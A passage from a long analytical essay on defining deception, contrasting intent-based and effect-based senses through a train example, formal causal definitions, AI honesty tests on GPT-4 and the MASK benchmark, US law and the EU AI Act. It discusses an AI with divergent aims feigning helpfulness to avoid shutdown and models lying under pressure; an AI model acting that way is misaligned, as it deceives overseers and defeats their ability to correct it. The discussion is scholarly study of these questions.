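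The accuracy measures give a different result. The enemy's credence that the army is weak is 0.1 both before and after it sees the army defend, so the commander hasn't made that credence less accurate. He has kept the enemy from finding out the truth. On Chisholm and Feehan's scheme, this counts as making the enemy keep a false belief rather than giving it a new one.

#### The train cases

The definition gives the expected results for the train story, assuming that Carol goes to the platform at whatever time Ben names and that Ben would rather be honest if honesty didn't change what she did. The last row adds the regretful Ben who calls out to his sister.

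| What Ben does | Carol's train leaves at | Ben intends her choice | Her belief is false | Ben doesn't share her belief | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "six" to mislead her | Five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says "six" to mislead her | Six | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Says "five" honestly | Six | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Says "five" honestly | Five | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calls "six" to his sister | Five | No | Yes | Yes | No |

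Ward and colleagues have their own versions of the innocent cases. In one, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time calls a ball in when it was out. He intends the player to believe him, but he believes the call himself. In the other, a submarine honestly reports a minefield's location to another submarine, but interference garbles the message. The sender wants to influence where the other submarine goes, but doesn't want it to have a false belief.

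On the traditional analysis, Ben may not have deceived Carol if her credence of 0.8 is too low to count as belief. Reading belief from behaviour solves this problem, because Carol only has to act on that credence. It also correctly counts the hostile witness who sends the seeker south as deceiving him. The seeker's credence in the truth went up, but the witness wanted him to act as though the object was in the south, which was false, and he did.

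But people often act on possibilities they think unlikely. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 30% chance of rain acts as though she knew it would rain, and would have left the umbrella at home if she had known it wouldn't. By this definition, she believes it will rain. The definition also excludes false beliefs that don't affect any decision. If Ben tells Carol that her speech went well, and she would do nothing differently if she knew it hadn't, then by this definition she doesn't believe it went well and he hasn't deceived her.

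The condition about the sender's belief can also give the wrong result. Suppose a salesman sincerely thinks a ladder is safe, but would say so even if he knew it wasn't. His behaviour doesn't depend on whether the ladder is safe, so by this definition he doesn't believe that it is. If the ladder turns out to be dangerous, the definition implies that he deceived the buyer, even though he made an honest mistake.

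Another weakness of the 2023 definition, which the 2024 paper corrects, is that it takes an agent to intend the *best possible* outcome of whatever it influences. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system an even higher reward. Under the 2023 definition, the system intends the user to watch when he falls asleep, which it can't influence, but not when its recommendation succeeds. The 2024 test reverses both results.

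#### A definition without beliefs or intentions

The same three researchers had previously tried to do without beliefs and intentions. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an *incentive* to deceive and illustrates it with an AI system that has an even chance of sharing its human overseer's aims. The system gains 1 point for acting in line with its own aims and loses 1 for acting against them. It also gains 10 if the overseer leaves it on and loses 10 if she shuts it down. The overseer gains 1 point for a right decision and loses 1 for a wrong one.

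If systems helped people only when they shared the overseer's aims, she would shut down every system that didn't help. A system with different aims would then get 1 − 10 = −9 by not helping and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping. So every system helps, and she leaves them all on. The system has an incentive to deceive her because its policy influences her decision, and if she could see its aims, this influence would disappear and she would decide differently.

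This definition covers much more than the later one. The 2022 paper says it applies to a system that deceives someone as a side effect of trying to make accurate predictions, and to one that keeps a person from information the system itself lacks. The paper suggests that such a high standard of truthfulness may be suitable where safety is critical. That is reasonable for an overseer, who can make a serious mistake whether or not anyone intended it. But a definition that includes side effects can't distinguish regretful Ben from deceptive Ben.

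### Testing a language model's intentions

Ward and colleagues also turned their test of intention into one that needs no access to an agent's beliefs or goals. If we guarantee an outcome and the agent changes its behaviour, it was acting to bring about that outcome. They proved that this test gives the same results as the original if the agent always makes the best choice, whatever we change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

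They first applied it to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One system was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right-hand end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another system, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

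They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, changed the prompt so that some outcome was already certain, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

| Original prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already on the way | GPT-4 first says to call for help and not to self-treat, but now recommends aspirin |
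| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting at bananas |
| The same | The user says "apple" | It goes on hinting at bananas |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user adds that he already knows how to make C-4 | It first translates them, but now refuses |

The first result suggests that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. The banana example is more convincing because the "apple" version is a control, which shows that GPT-4 didn't simply react to the name of a fruit. In a further version, GPT-4 had to get the user to say "monkey" before "banana". It gave hints for "monkey" until the user said it and then moved on, as expected under the test if getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to an end.

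The explosives example shows how the test can fail. Taken literally, the result means that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order for the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have already known, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the extra sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. One could check this by naming C-4 without saying that the user already knew how to make it.

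These are single demonstrations with one early model, and they don't show how often it would respond this way. They also test only intention, since nobody in them ends up with a false belief. A test for deception would have to ensure that the listener held the false belief whatever the model said. For example, a model selling a used car could learn that the buyer already believed the brakes were sound. If it then stopped praising the brakes, that would be some evidence that it had praised them to produce this belief. But it might also have stopped because the buyer didn't need to hear it again, and an honest seller of a car with good brakes would do the same. The test shows that the seller was trying to produce a belief, but we would still need to know whether the seller thought that belief was true.

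### Comparing what a model says with what it seems to believe

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of honesty in language models really measure accuracy, meaning whether the model's beliefs are correct. Their test compares a model's statements with its beliefs instead of with the truth.

According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark first elicits a model's beliefs and then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. It has over 1,500 hand-prepared examples in six categories. One category concerns well-known facts. In another, the model's instructions give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story, so there is no need to ask what it believes. The other four involve standing by an earlier falsehood, making up statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods,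 and writing disinformation on request.

A model can score higher than another on a test of accuracy and still be less honest. Suppose one model has the correct belief on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, but under pressure it says the opposite of what it believes 30% of the time. It gives 63 true answers where its belief was right and 3 where its belief was wrong, for a total of 66. A second model has the correct belief on only 60 questions but always says what it believes, so it gives 60 true answers.

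Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on their benchmark but not more honest. Most of the leading models of the time did well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure. Simple methods, such as intervening on a model's internal representations, made them more honest.

If we tested Ben this way, we would first ask him when the train leaves, and he would say "five". He would fail the test if he then told Carol "six", even if the train did leave at six, and pass if he told her "five", even if he was wrong. The test therefore distinguishes lying from honest error without considering the effect on Carol.

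A statement can contradict the speaker's belief without being intended to mislead anyone. A user who asks a model for disinformation presumably knows that it is false. The model contradicts its own belief when it writes the disinformation, but it doesn't mislead the user, and it may be following instructions without aiming to affect later readers. Someone can also intend to mislead without contradicting any belief, as Mary did when she said that Valentino had been ill.

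### Can we know what a speaker believes or intends?

The main objection to all these methods is that they rely on beliefs and intentions that may be impossible to establish. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify them. The benchmark's comparison between two answers is valid only if the first answer gives the model's belief and that belief hasn't changed before the second. Someone who has just defended a claim may come to believe it, and something similar could happen in a model that stands by its earlier falsehood. The rewording that applies the pressure may also change how the model interprets the question, as "C-4" may have done for GPT-4.

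A better check is to find a decision in which the speaker gains by being right. If Ben is taking the same train as Carol, and he tells her "six" but goes to the platform at five, we have good evidence that he didn't believe what he said. The same check could work for a model that has to use the disputed fact in its own task. But Ben might go at six if he knew we were watching, and a model might behave differently if it could tell that the task was a test.

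Intentions are even harder to establish, because the test compares what the agent did with what it would have done in a situation that didn't arise. Language models are easier to test than Ben because we can vary the prompt and run them again, but the behavioural test is very easy to pass. Ward and colleagues admit that it may apply to anything that adapts its behaviour. A thermostat passes the test for intending to warm the room, because it turns on the heating and wouldn't do so if the room were already warm. They reply that the test becomes more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent, and argue that GPT-4 came close enough because it adapted to a wide range of tasks.

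That argument is weaker for deception than for tasks in general. A system can be good at translation and programming without tracking what its listener believes, and it can't aim to cause a false belief that it doesn't represent. Such a system could still have learned to say whatever made people buy. It would change its words if the sale were already certain, so the test would show that it intended the sale. The test would show that it also intended the buyer's mistake only if it would change its words when the mistake was certain but the sale was not.

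## Which sense do laws against deception use?

Unlike a philosopher, a judge with a case to decide can't leave open whether a speaker meant to mislead. Lawmakers can make the judge's task easier by defining deception in terms of something other than intention. *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* (Klass, 2012) describes three methods in American law, which differ in what a judge, jury or agency has to find out.

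| Method | Question to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | Did someone make an untrue statement? | The tort of deceit |
| Purpose-based | Did someone act in order to mislead? | Fraudulent concealment |
| Causal-predictive | Is the conduct likely to give people false beliefs? | Much consumer protection by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

Under an interpretive law, a statement means what a reasonable listener would take it to mean, which can go beyond the literal words. In a case Klass describes, the buyer of an oil storage facility asked repeatedly about leaks, and the seller, Texaco, told the buyer about one. The court held that mentioning one leak could imply that Texaco knew of no others.

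The purpose-based method covers tricks that involve no statement. In *Schneider v. Heath*, an English case from 1813, a shipowner kept his boat afloat so that the buyer wouldn't discover its rotten hull. Klass points out that leaving the boat in the water because the dry dock was full wouldn't have been concealment. The buyer would have been just as ignorant, so the rule distinguishes the two owners by purpose, just as we distinguished the Ben who calls out to inform his sister from the Ben who calls out to mislead Carol.

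Klass illustrates the causal-predictive method with an FTC study of mortgage disclosure forms. Researchers gave about 800 recent mortgage customers either an existing form or a new one and tested what they understood. Customers who received the new form did significantly better. The researchers didn't have to decide whether the old form was false or whether anyone had designed it to confuse people.

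Purpose-based laws use the intent sense, and causal-predictive laws use the effect sense, with a predicted effect instead of a measured one. Interpretive laws use neither sense and are closer to Sobel's definition of lying, which depends on what a message means and whether it is true.

### The consumer-protection standard

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but doesn't define "deceptive". The FTC explained how it understands the word in a policy statement of 1983, and the FTC (2016) has since restated the same test. A practice is deceptive if:

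1. it is likely to mislead consumers, whether by what it says, what it leaves out or in some other way;
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about a product.

None of these conditions concerns the seller's state of mind. If Ben sold train tickets and mistakenly put up a sign with the wrong departure time, the sign could be deceptive by this standard. Purpose matters in some narrower federal rules, however. Klass cites the rule on bait advertising, which covers a shop that advertises one product in order to sell people another, but not a shop that runs out of the advertised product.

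The standard doesn't require an actual effect either. The government doesn't have to prove that an advertisement misled anyone, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. The standard therefore differs from the accuracy measures, which score what happened to a particular receiver. It is more like the sender's expected effect, except that the agency makes the prediction and knows the facts about the product.

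Under the agency's policy statement, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so the agency also doesn't average over everyone who sees the message. Suppose 1,000 shoppers start with a credence of 0.5 in the truth about a product. A label raises it to 0.9 for 800 shoppers and lowers it to 0.2 for the other 200. The average Brier penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the label informs shoppers on average, but it can still be deceptive if a fifth of them is a significant minority. Averaging would let a seller offset one customer's error against another's knowledge, which seems a poor way to protect the misled customer.

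The third condition, like the all-knowing observer's test, excludes errors that don't affect decisions. A label that gives the wrong founding year for a company isn't deceptive if nobody would buy anything different after learning the correct year.

### The tort of deceit

A *tort* is a wrong for which the victim can sue. Klass quotes the elements of the tort of deceit from the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. These elements are much stricter than the FTC's conditions.

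| | Deceit | The FTC's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | An untrue assertion, in words or actions | Any statement, omission or practice likely to mislead |
| State of mind | The speaker acts fraudulently, to make someone act on the assertion | Not an element |
| Effect | The victim justifiably relies on the assertion and loses money | A likely effect on reasonable consumers is enough |

If Carol loses money by relying on what Ben says about the train, she can win a claim for deceit only in the "intended and misleading" case. This is also the only one of the four cases that counts as deception on the traditional philosophical analysis. But "fraudulently" covers more than lying. Gergen explains in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* that a speaker also acts fraudulently if he consciously disregards a risk that his statement is false, or knows that he is less sure of it than he implies. Michael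 would therefore be liable for vouching for the bridge if Gertrude lost money by relying on him, so the law matches Carson's view on this point.

Klass classes deceit as interpretive, though it may look like a clear example of the intent sense. He thinks the untrue statement identifies the wrong, while the speaker's state of mind mainly determines how the law should respond. He adds that courts rarely require separate proof of an intention to deceive once the plaintiff has shown that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

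According to Gergen, deceit used to depend much more on purpose. A plaintiff had to show that the speaker intended to influence that particular plaintiff. In a 1928 Michigan case, a company's officers had published false information about its finances to persuade people to buy its bonds. Investors who relied on the same information to buy the company's shares lost their case, because the officers hadn't intended to influence them. American courts later relaxed the rule to require only that the speaker had "reason to expect" that the plaintiff would rely on the statement.

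This change replaced intended effects with foreseeable ones. Suppose Dora posts her false notice about the train only to keep Ben at home, but he forwards it to Carol, as Dora could have expected, and Carol loses the price of her ticket. Carol would have no claim against Dora under the old rule but might have one under the new rule.

Gergen argues that the change backfired. Once courts stopped asking whether the speaker intended the victim to rely on the statement, they began asking whether a reasonable person would have relied on it. Many graduates sued lower-tier law schools for publishing misleading employment statistics. Courts dismissed most of these claims because the graduates' reliance was unreasonable, so the graduates never had the chance to look for evidence of what the schools intended. Gergen would bring back the old rule, under which a gullible victim could win by proving that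 the speaker set out to exploit her gullibility.

He is right that a fraudster shouldn't escape because his victim was foolish. But the old rule didn't protect sensible people whom the fraudster wasn't trying to mislead but could have expected to mislead. Courts could protect both groups by accepting proof either that the speaker intended the plaintiff to rely on the statement or that her reliance was reasonable and foreseeable.

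Cox argues in *Deceit Is Not Deception (And Other Truths)* that the tort of deceit has always been about manipulation, by deception or by other means. She thinks this explains why a false statement must be material, and why people have been able to sue over statements that the speaker believed. The first point isn't decisive, because a tort about deception that compensates people for losses would also exclude lies that cause none. The second is harder to fit with the traditional analysis, which excludes speakers who believe what they say. If Cox is right, the tort is weak evidence for any definition of deception.

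### Why use one method rather than another?

Klass compares the methods by what conduct they can reach, what evidence they need and who is competent to apply them.

Purpose-based laws can cover tricks that no lawmaker has thought of. Courts have long avoided defining fraud, because a definition would show crafty people how to get round it. But these laws work only if someone can prove the actor's purpose, and they don't cover innocent mistakes or confusing small print.

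Interpretive laws require evidence only of what a statement meant and whether it was true, which is usually easier to establish than a purpose. People also know in advance what such laws require, because they already know how to avoid lying. But these laws don't cover the shipowner, who said nothing false. They also give only a yes-or-no answer, so they can't show that one truthful warning is much clearer than another.

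Causal-predictive laws can be used to compare two truthful warnings. They can also cover conduct that is neither true nor false, such as selling a cheap printer that needs expensive cartridges, which may lead buyers to underestimate what they will spend. But these laws work only for conduct that recurs in much the same form, because studies need repetition and cost too much to carry out for a single sale. They also have to give specific instructions, since it would be unfair to tell people only to avoid anything likely to cause false beliefs. New York, for example, doesn't let a business use a printed consumer contract as evidence if the type is smaller than 8-point.

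Klass illustrates the limits of this method with the case of Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow. Over sixteen months, a dance school flattered her into buying 2,302 hours of lessons for just over $31,000. Researchers could test whether medals like the bronze, silver and gold ones the school awarded her make people buy more lessons, but they could hardly reproduce her whole relationship with the school. A court could still consider what the school had told her and what it was trying to do.

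These differences also affect who should apply each method. Klass thinks judges and juries are good at deciding what someone meant or was trying to do, while agencies are better at evaluating studies. He therefore thinks a federal appeals court may have had this backwards when it let the FTC decide what some cheese advertisements implied without outside evidence of how consumers understood them. The court reasoned that the FTC had more expertise than a court.

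Most of Klass's reasons concern cost, proof and fair warning, not what deception is. A legislature that cared only about effects might still prohibit false statements, because they are easy to identify and usually mislead people. So we can't infer from a law's wording alone which sense the legislature had in mind.

### Three methods in one statute

The Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, shows how the methods can work together. It makes advertisers liable whether or not they meant to mislead anyone, but Klass finds that the evidence a plaintiff needs depends on what she can show about the advertisement.

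| What the plaintiff shows | Is evidence of its effect, such as a consumer survey, also required? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement is literally false | No | Interpretive |
| It is literally true but has a false implication | Usually | Causal-predictive |
| The advertiser intended it to mislead | In several courts, no | Purpose-based |

In the leading case on intention, the truck rental company Jartran compared its own temporary promotional prices in advertisements with its rival U-Haul's standard prices plus temporary fees. Because Jartran had spent a great deal of money trying to deceive consumers, the appeals court presumed that the advertisements had deceived them, though Jartran could try to prove that they had not.

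This rule treats intention as evidence of an effect. Suppose advertisers meant 20 of 100 disputed advertisements to mislead people, and 16 of those do. Of the other 80, 8 mislead people. Proof of intention then raises the probability that an advertisement misleads people from 24% to 80%. The presumption is therefore reasonable, but so is letting advertisers challenge it, because 4 of the 20 advertisements meant to mislead people did not. The rule would make no sense if intending to mislead people were the same as misleading them. Klass gives a second justification for the rule, that setting out to deceive the public deserves punishment whatever its effect.

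The boundaries are less clear than in the table. In one case, the food-processor maker Robot-Coupe used the headline "Robot-Coupe: 21, Cuisinart: 0" to announce that all 21 of France's three-star restaurants had chosen its professional model. The headline implied that the restaurants had rejected a Cuisinart professional model, but Cuisinart didn't make one. The judge treated the implication as a literal falsehood, so no survey was needed. Judges also decide without surveys whether a slogan such as "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." is mere sales talk. Klass sees a possible inconsistency here, because courts otherwise distrust a judge's own sense of what an advertisement implies.

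### Should philosophers recognise negligent deception?

Legal scholars disagree about how to define deception in general. *Deception in Morality and Law* (Alexander and Sherwin, 2003) defines it as words or conduct intended to cause false beliefs. *The Law of Deception* (Klass, 2018) defines it as wrongfully causing a false belief, which can include careless and even innocent misstatements.

In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, Shiffrin (2019) argues that philosophers have focused too much on deception as wrongful manipulation. Several areas of law recognise negligent deception, and she thinks philosophy should too. She connects negligent deception with relationships in which people depend on one another for knowledge and can therefore be responsible for what others believe. In a related argument, summarised in *New paper on deceptive advertising from Seana Shiffrin* (2015), she defends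 holding advertisers responsible for some of their customers' mistakes as an attractive form of social cooperation.

To test Shiffrin's proposal, suppose Ben tells Carol "five" because he glanced at last year's timetable, although the current one was hanging beside it. Now suppose instead that he read the current timetable carefully but was misled by a misprint. In both cases he believes what he says and sends Carol to the platform at the wrong time. She has a complaint against him in the first case that she doesn't have in the second, and we can't explain it by his aims or his effect on her. Shiffrin is right that we overlook this wrong if we consider only intention.

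She also says that negligent deception may be wrong even when intentional deception about the same information would be permissible. This is plausible too. Suppose a party for Carol starts at seven. If Ben tells her eight so that the other guests can surprise her, he probably does nothing wrong. But if no surprise is planned and he tells her eight because he didn't bother to read the invitation, she misses an hour of her party for no reason.

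The law gives less support to using the word "deception" for this wrong. Deceit requires at least recklessness, and Klass notes that the law treats negligent misrepresentation as a separate tort, for which victims can get compensation but not punitive damages. A party to a contract can cancel the contract because of the other party's material false statement, even if that statement was neither fraudulent nor negligent. The FTC's conditions go further than Shiffrin's proposal, since they mention neither intention nor carelessness. A philosopher who followed the law could therefore require recklessness, carelessness or no fault at all for deception, depending on which law she followed.

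Shiffrin recognises that we would also have to distinguish negligent deception from mere misunderstanding. Perhaps a speaker is negligent if she could easily have prevented a likely error. This would explain why Steffi was careless if she knew that Paul was interested in C. S. Lewis, since she only had to say "David". But Klass describes carrying an umbrella back to his office on a dry day. His colleague Naomi knows that he follows the forecast, so she concludes that it will rain. Although he could easily have corrected her, he says that he hasn't deceived her unless he meant to fool her or had a duty to prevent the mistake.

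So we need to know what people owe each other as well as how easily an error could be prevented, and Shiffrin's appeal to relationships is a promising way to work that out. But this doesn't require a third sense of "deceptive", because we can describe negligent deception as misleading someone, in the effect sense, by failing to take the care one owed them.

### "The objective, or the effect"

The European Union's AI Act refers to both the aim and the effect of a technique. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system does this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and causes them to take a decision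 they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes these conditions as cumulative.

The objective or effect is distorted behaviour, not false belief, so the Act doesn't define "deceptive" in either sense. If "purposefully" applies to "deceptive" as well as "manipulative", someone apparently has to use the technique on purpose, even if nobody intends the distortion. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the prohibition applies even without an intention to manipulate, which is easiest to reconcile with the text if "purposefully" describes how a technique works or applies only to "manipulative".

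On that reading, the ban could cover a sales system that has learned to say whatever makes people buy, and no one would have to establish whether the system represents its customers' beliefs. The reference to an objective seems to matter less. Suppose a company builds a system to trick people into taking out ruinous loans, but everyone sees through it. The company had the objective, but the system didn't change anyone's decision. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover this attempt, even though the company's conduct was deceptive in the intent sense.

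## Can one formal notion cover both senses?

The LessWrong post about the police interview suggests that no single definition may capture both senses, because a definition based on effects seems to conflict with one based on whether the suspect knowingly lies. The commenter who distinguished the two senses argued that no one formalism could cover them, partly because it would have to represent four possible states with a single yes-or-no property, "deceptive".

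The four states are the four cases in the train story. Whether the argument works depends on whether "one notion" means one yes-or-no property, one quantity, or one framework in which we can define both senses.

### One property

The argument shows that no single property can cover both senses. If a label applied exactly when a message was deceptive in the effect sense, and also exactly when sending it was deceptive in the intent sense, the two senses would always apply together. But only the effect sense applies when Ben honestly says "five" and the train leaves at six, and only the intent sense applies when he says "six" to mislead Carol and the train does leave at six. Either case refutes the proposal, so the commenter didn't need all four cases.

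Counting the possible labelings gives the same result. There are 16 ways to label each of the four cases yes or no. With two of them, we can always tell from the label whether Ben misled Carol, and with another two, we can always tell whether he meant to, but no labeling always lets us tell both.

However, a single property can depend on several conditions even if we can't always tell from it which ones are met. Murder, roughly speaking, requires a death and an intention to kill. If we learn only that something wasn't murder, we don't know whether it was a failed attempt or a fatal accident, but murder is still one concept. "Deceptive" could also be one concept, requiring both the effect and the intent, or at least one of them.

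| Case | Both conditions | Either condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and misleading | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Intended but not misleading | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Misleading but not intended | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Neither | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

Requiring both effect and intent comes close to the traditional analysis, but it groups Ben's failed lie with his honest, correct answer, and Carol would want to tell those apart before asking him again. Requiring either one groups his honest mistake with his successful lie. That might help someone who wants a list of statements that call for some response, but an honest mistake calls for correcting Carol, while a failed lie calls for speaking to Ben.

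How often the two senses disagree depends on how well informed the speaker is. Suppose Ben makes 100 statements to Carol, half of them honest and half meant to mislead her, and she trusts him throughout. If he is right about the train 90% of the time, the two senses disagree about only 10 statements, five failed lies and five honest mistakes. If he is right only 60% of the time, they disagree about 40. People usually know the truth about the things they lie about, which may be why the single word "deception" is enough in ordinary speech.

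The first column of the table also leaves out whether the false belief came about as planned. Suppose Carol has read the timetable and knows that her train leaves at five. Ben says "six" to make her miss it, but she thinks he is telling her the platform, which is actually two. He meant to mislead her and his words did mislead her, but not in the way he planned. A definition that requires only intent and effect would count this as an ordinary successful lie, so it needs a further condition that connects the false belief with the plan.

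### One quantity

A number can represent four states, so the commenter's argument doesn't rule out a single quantity, but finding a meaningful one is difficult.

We could add the change in Carol's surprise at the truth to the change Ben expected. In bits, this gives 2.44 for his successful lie, 0.84 for his honest mistake, 0.44 for his failed lie and −1.16 for his honest, correct answer. On this scale, the honest mistake is more deceptive than the failed lie, but the order reverses if we give the change Ben expected more than 1.25 times as much weight as the actual change. Accuracy doesn't determine which weight to use, and someone who wants to catch trains would probably choose a different one from someone deciding whether to forgive Ben.

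A more natural approach is to use one formula twice. Let *q*(ω) be Carol's credence in state ω before she hears statement *s*, and *q*(ω given *s*) her credence afterwards. The formula is

D(*P*) = the sum over all ω of *P*(ω) × [log *q*(ω) − log *q*(ω given *s*)],

where *P* is a set of probabilities that we still have to choose. If *P* gives the true state a probability of 1, the formula gives the actual change in Carol's surprise. If *P* is Ben's credences, it gives the change he expects.

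This common form helps explain how the two senses are related. When a sender's credences match the frequencies and he knows how the receiver will respond, the expected effect of his strategy equals its average effect, even though the two can differ for a single message. Suppose Ben is 90% confident of five on each of ten days, the train leaves at five on nine of them, and he says "six" every time. Carol's surprise rises by 1.32 bits on nine days and falls by 0.68 on the other, so the average increase is 1.12 bits, as he expected. But if the train leaves at five on only six of the ten days, and Ben, still 90% confident, honestly says "five" each time, he expects to reduce Carol's surprise by 0.48 bits but increases it by 0.12 on average.

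So the same formula gives two answers, and neither depends on whether Ben regrets that Carol will overhear him or wants her to, because the formula doesn't include his aims.

### One framework

A causal model can include what the formula leaves out. For the train story we need a few variables joined by arrows:

- the departure time affects what Ben believes;
- Ben's beliefs and aims affect what he says;
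- what he says affects Carol's credences, which affect when she goes to the platform;
- her choice and the departure time determine whether she catches the train.

We apply the effect sense by holding the departure time fixed and comparing Carol's accuracy with and without Ben's words. We don't need to know his beliefs or aims, because in this model they affect her only through what he says. We apply the intent sense by asking what Ben would have said if Carol were going to make the mistake anyway. The real departure time then matters only through his beliefs about it. The structural causal games of Ward, Toni and Belardinelli are models of this kind, although their definition of deception covers only cases where the deceiver succeeds.

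The model can also supply the missing connection in the platform example. We can say that Ben deceives Carol if he chose his words to cause a false belief in her and they caused that belief.

So the commenter was wrong if "formalism" means a framework. But sharing a framework is a weaker kind of unity than being one notion. A model of a seaside town could include both rainfall and ice-cream sales without making them one notion. The causal model of deception does a little better because it explains why the two senses usually agree and when they don't. In both Ben's honest mistake and his failed lie, the senses disagree because he is wrong about the train. They can also disagree because of something later in the causal chain. If Carol doesn't trust Ben, he can know the right time, lie about it and have no effect.

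### Does function unify deception?

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, argues that a thing is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. Krstić claims that this one simple view explains deception by animals and plants, deception between people, and self-deception.

Krstić argues that function can distinguish deception from accidents and mistakes in people as well as in fireflies, because a person's intention gives an act its function. Suppose a scammer tells you that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, and asks for $10 to cover the transfer fee. The lie's function is to give you a false belief, and your money is the benefit the scammer gets if it works. If you see through the story but send the money anyway, the scammer gets the money without deceiving you.

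People who mislead without realising it, like the Venetian women who used belladonna, fall between the liar and the firefly. Another example is the job candidate who follows the advice not to "be yourself" at an academic interview and copies the manner of an ideal candidate. Krstić thinks most such candidates only want the job and don't see themselves as misleading anyone. Their behaviour persists because hiring committees choose people who seem ideal, so it still has the function of misleading.

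#### Deceiving oneself

The view is most promising for self-deception, where requiring an intention would mean that people hide their own plans from themselves. Some philosophers avoid this paradox by dividing the mind into parts, but then one part deceives another and nobody deceives himself. Others divide the person over time. Someone who deliberately writes down the wrong time for a boring meeting can deceive his later self, but this doesn't explain how people deceive themselves in the present.

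Mele instead drops the requirement of intention. In his example, Sid wants to believe that his classmate Roz loves him. She refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, but his desire distorts how he reads this evidence, and he concludes that she is playing hard to get.

Krstić thinks that, on this account, Sid has only made a mistake, and he uses a distinction from J. L. Austin to explain why. If I shoot your donkey because I think it is mine, I kill it by mistake. If I aim at my own donkey and it moves as I fire, I kill yours by accident. Sid's desire explains his belief, so the belief isn't an accident, but he still takes a false belief for a true one, like someone who sincerely tells you that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

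Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, therefore gives three conditions. A person deceives himself about something if:

1. he does something because of a desire, an emotion, an interest or an unconscious strategy;
2. the function of doing it in that context is to mislead;
3. he ends up misled because it has that function.

Sid meets these conditions if explaining away Roz's refusals has the function of misleading. He doesn't have to intend to mislead himself or know that he is, so the paradox doesn't arise. The function doesn't have to be to mislead *him*, either. Some weak crayfish have large claws that make them look strong, and they start fights they are likely to lose. If they don't know they are weak, claws whose function is to mislead rivals have misled them too.

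The longer work adds the condition that self-deceivers are not behaving as they normally do. Krstić prefers this test to asking what impartial people would believe on the same evidence. Most of Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his discovery that doctors could prevent childbed fever by disinfecting their hands, so their opinion would have made him look self-deceived. But the new condition makes the theory less unified, since nothing like it applies to deceiving other people. A habitual liar deceives others while behaving as usual. The condition also seems to exclude someone who has always explained away his own failures, unless "normally" refers to how he reasons about other things.

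A more serious problem is how to identify the function. Sid's explanations comfort him because he believes them, and they would comfort him just as much if Roz did love him. The grocers' heavy scales, by contrast, bring in extra money only because their readings are false. One could reasonably say that the function of Sid's rationalising is to produce a welcome belief, and that the falsehood is a by-product. Krstić reasons this way about rival theories, saying that a mental process whose function is to reduce anxiety or restore consistency misleads only by mistake. He replies that rationalisations are fairly uncontroversially designed to mislead, but concedes that other cases are less clear. A husband who ignores signs that his wife doesn't love him may only be reacting to stress.

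#### The mixed cases again

Suppose function does unify everything Krstić wants it to. We still need to see what his account does with the two mixed cases.

| What Ben does | Function is to mislead | Carol is misled | Krstić's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies successfully | Yes | Yes | Deceptive, and there is deception |
| Lies but is wrong about the train | Yes | No | Deceptive, but there is no deception |
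| Makes an honest mistake | No | Yes | Merely misleading |
| Is honest and correct | No | No | Neither |

Krstić admits that people say "You deceived me" after an honest mistake, but he thinks the word then means only "misled". He compares it with "Your smile is a lie", which means that the smile is fake. His theory therefore excludes the effect sense as a looser use of the word. This is a reasonable choice for a theory of deception, but he can't then rely on the word "self-deception" as evidence that self-deception is a kind of deception. He says that anyone who denies that it is has the burden of proof, but "self-deception" could be another loose use, like "My memory deceived me".

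Failed lies show that the theory still contains two properties. An act is deceptive if it has the function of misleading, but there is deception only if it also misleads someone. These two conditions produce the same four cases as before. Krstić has replaced intention with function, which is broader and covers both fireflies and liars, but he hasn't merged function with effect.

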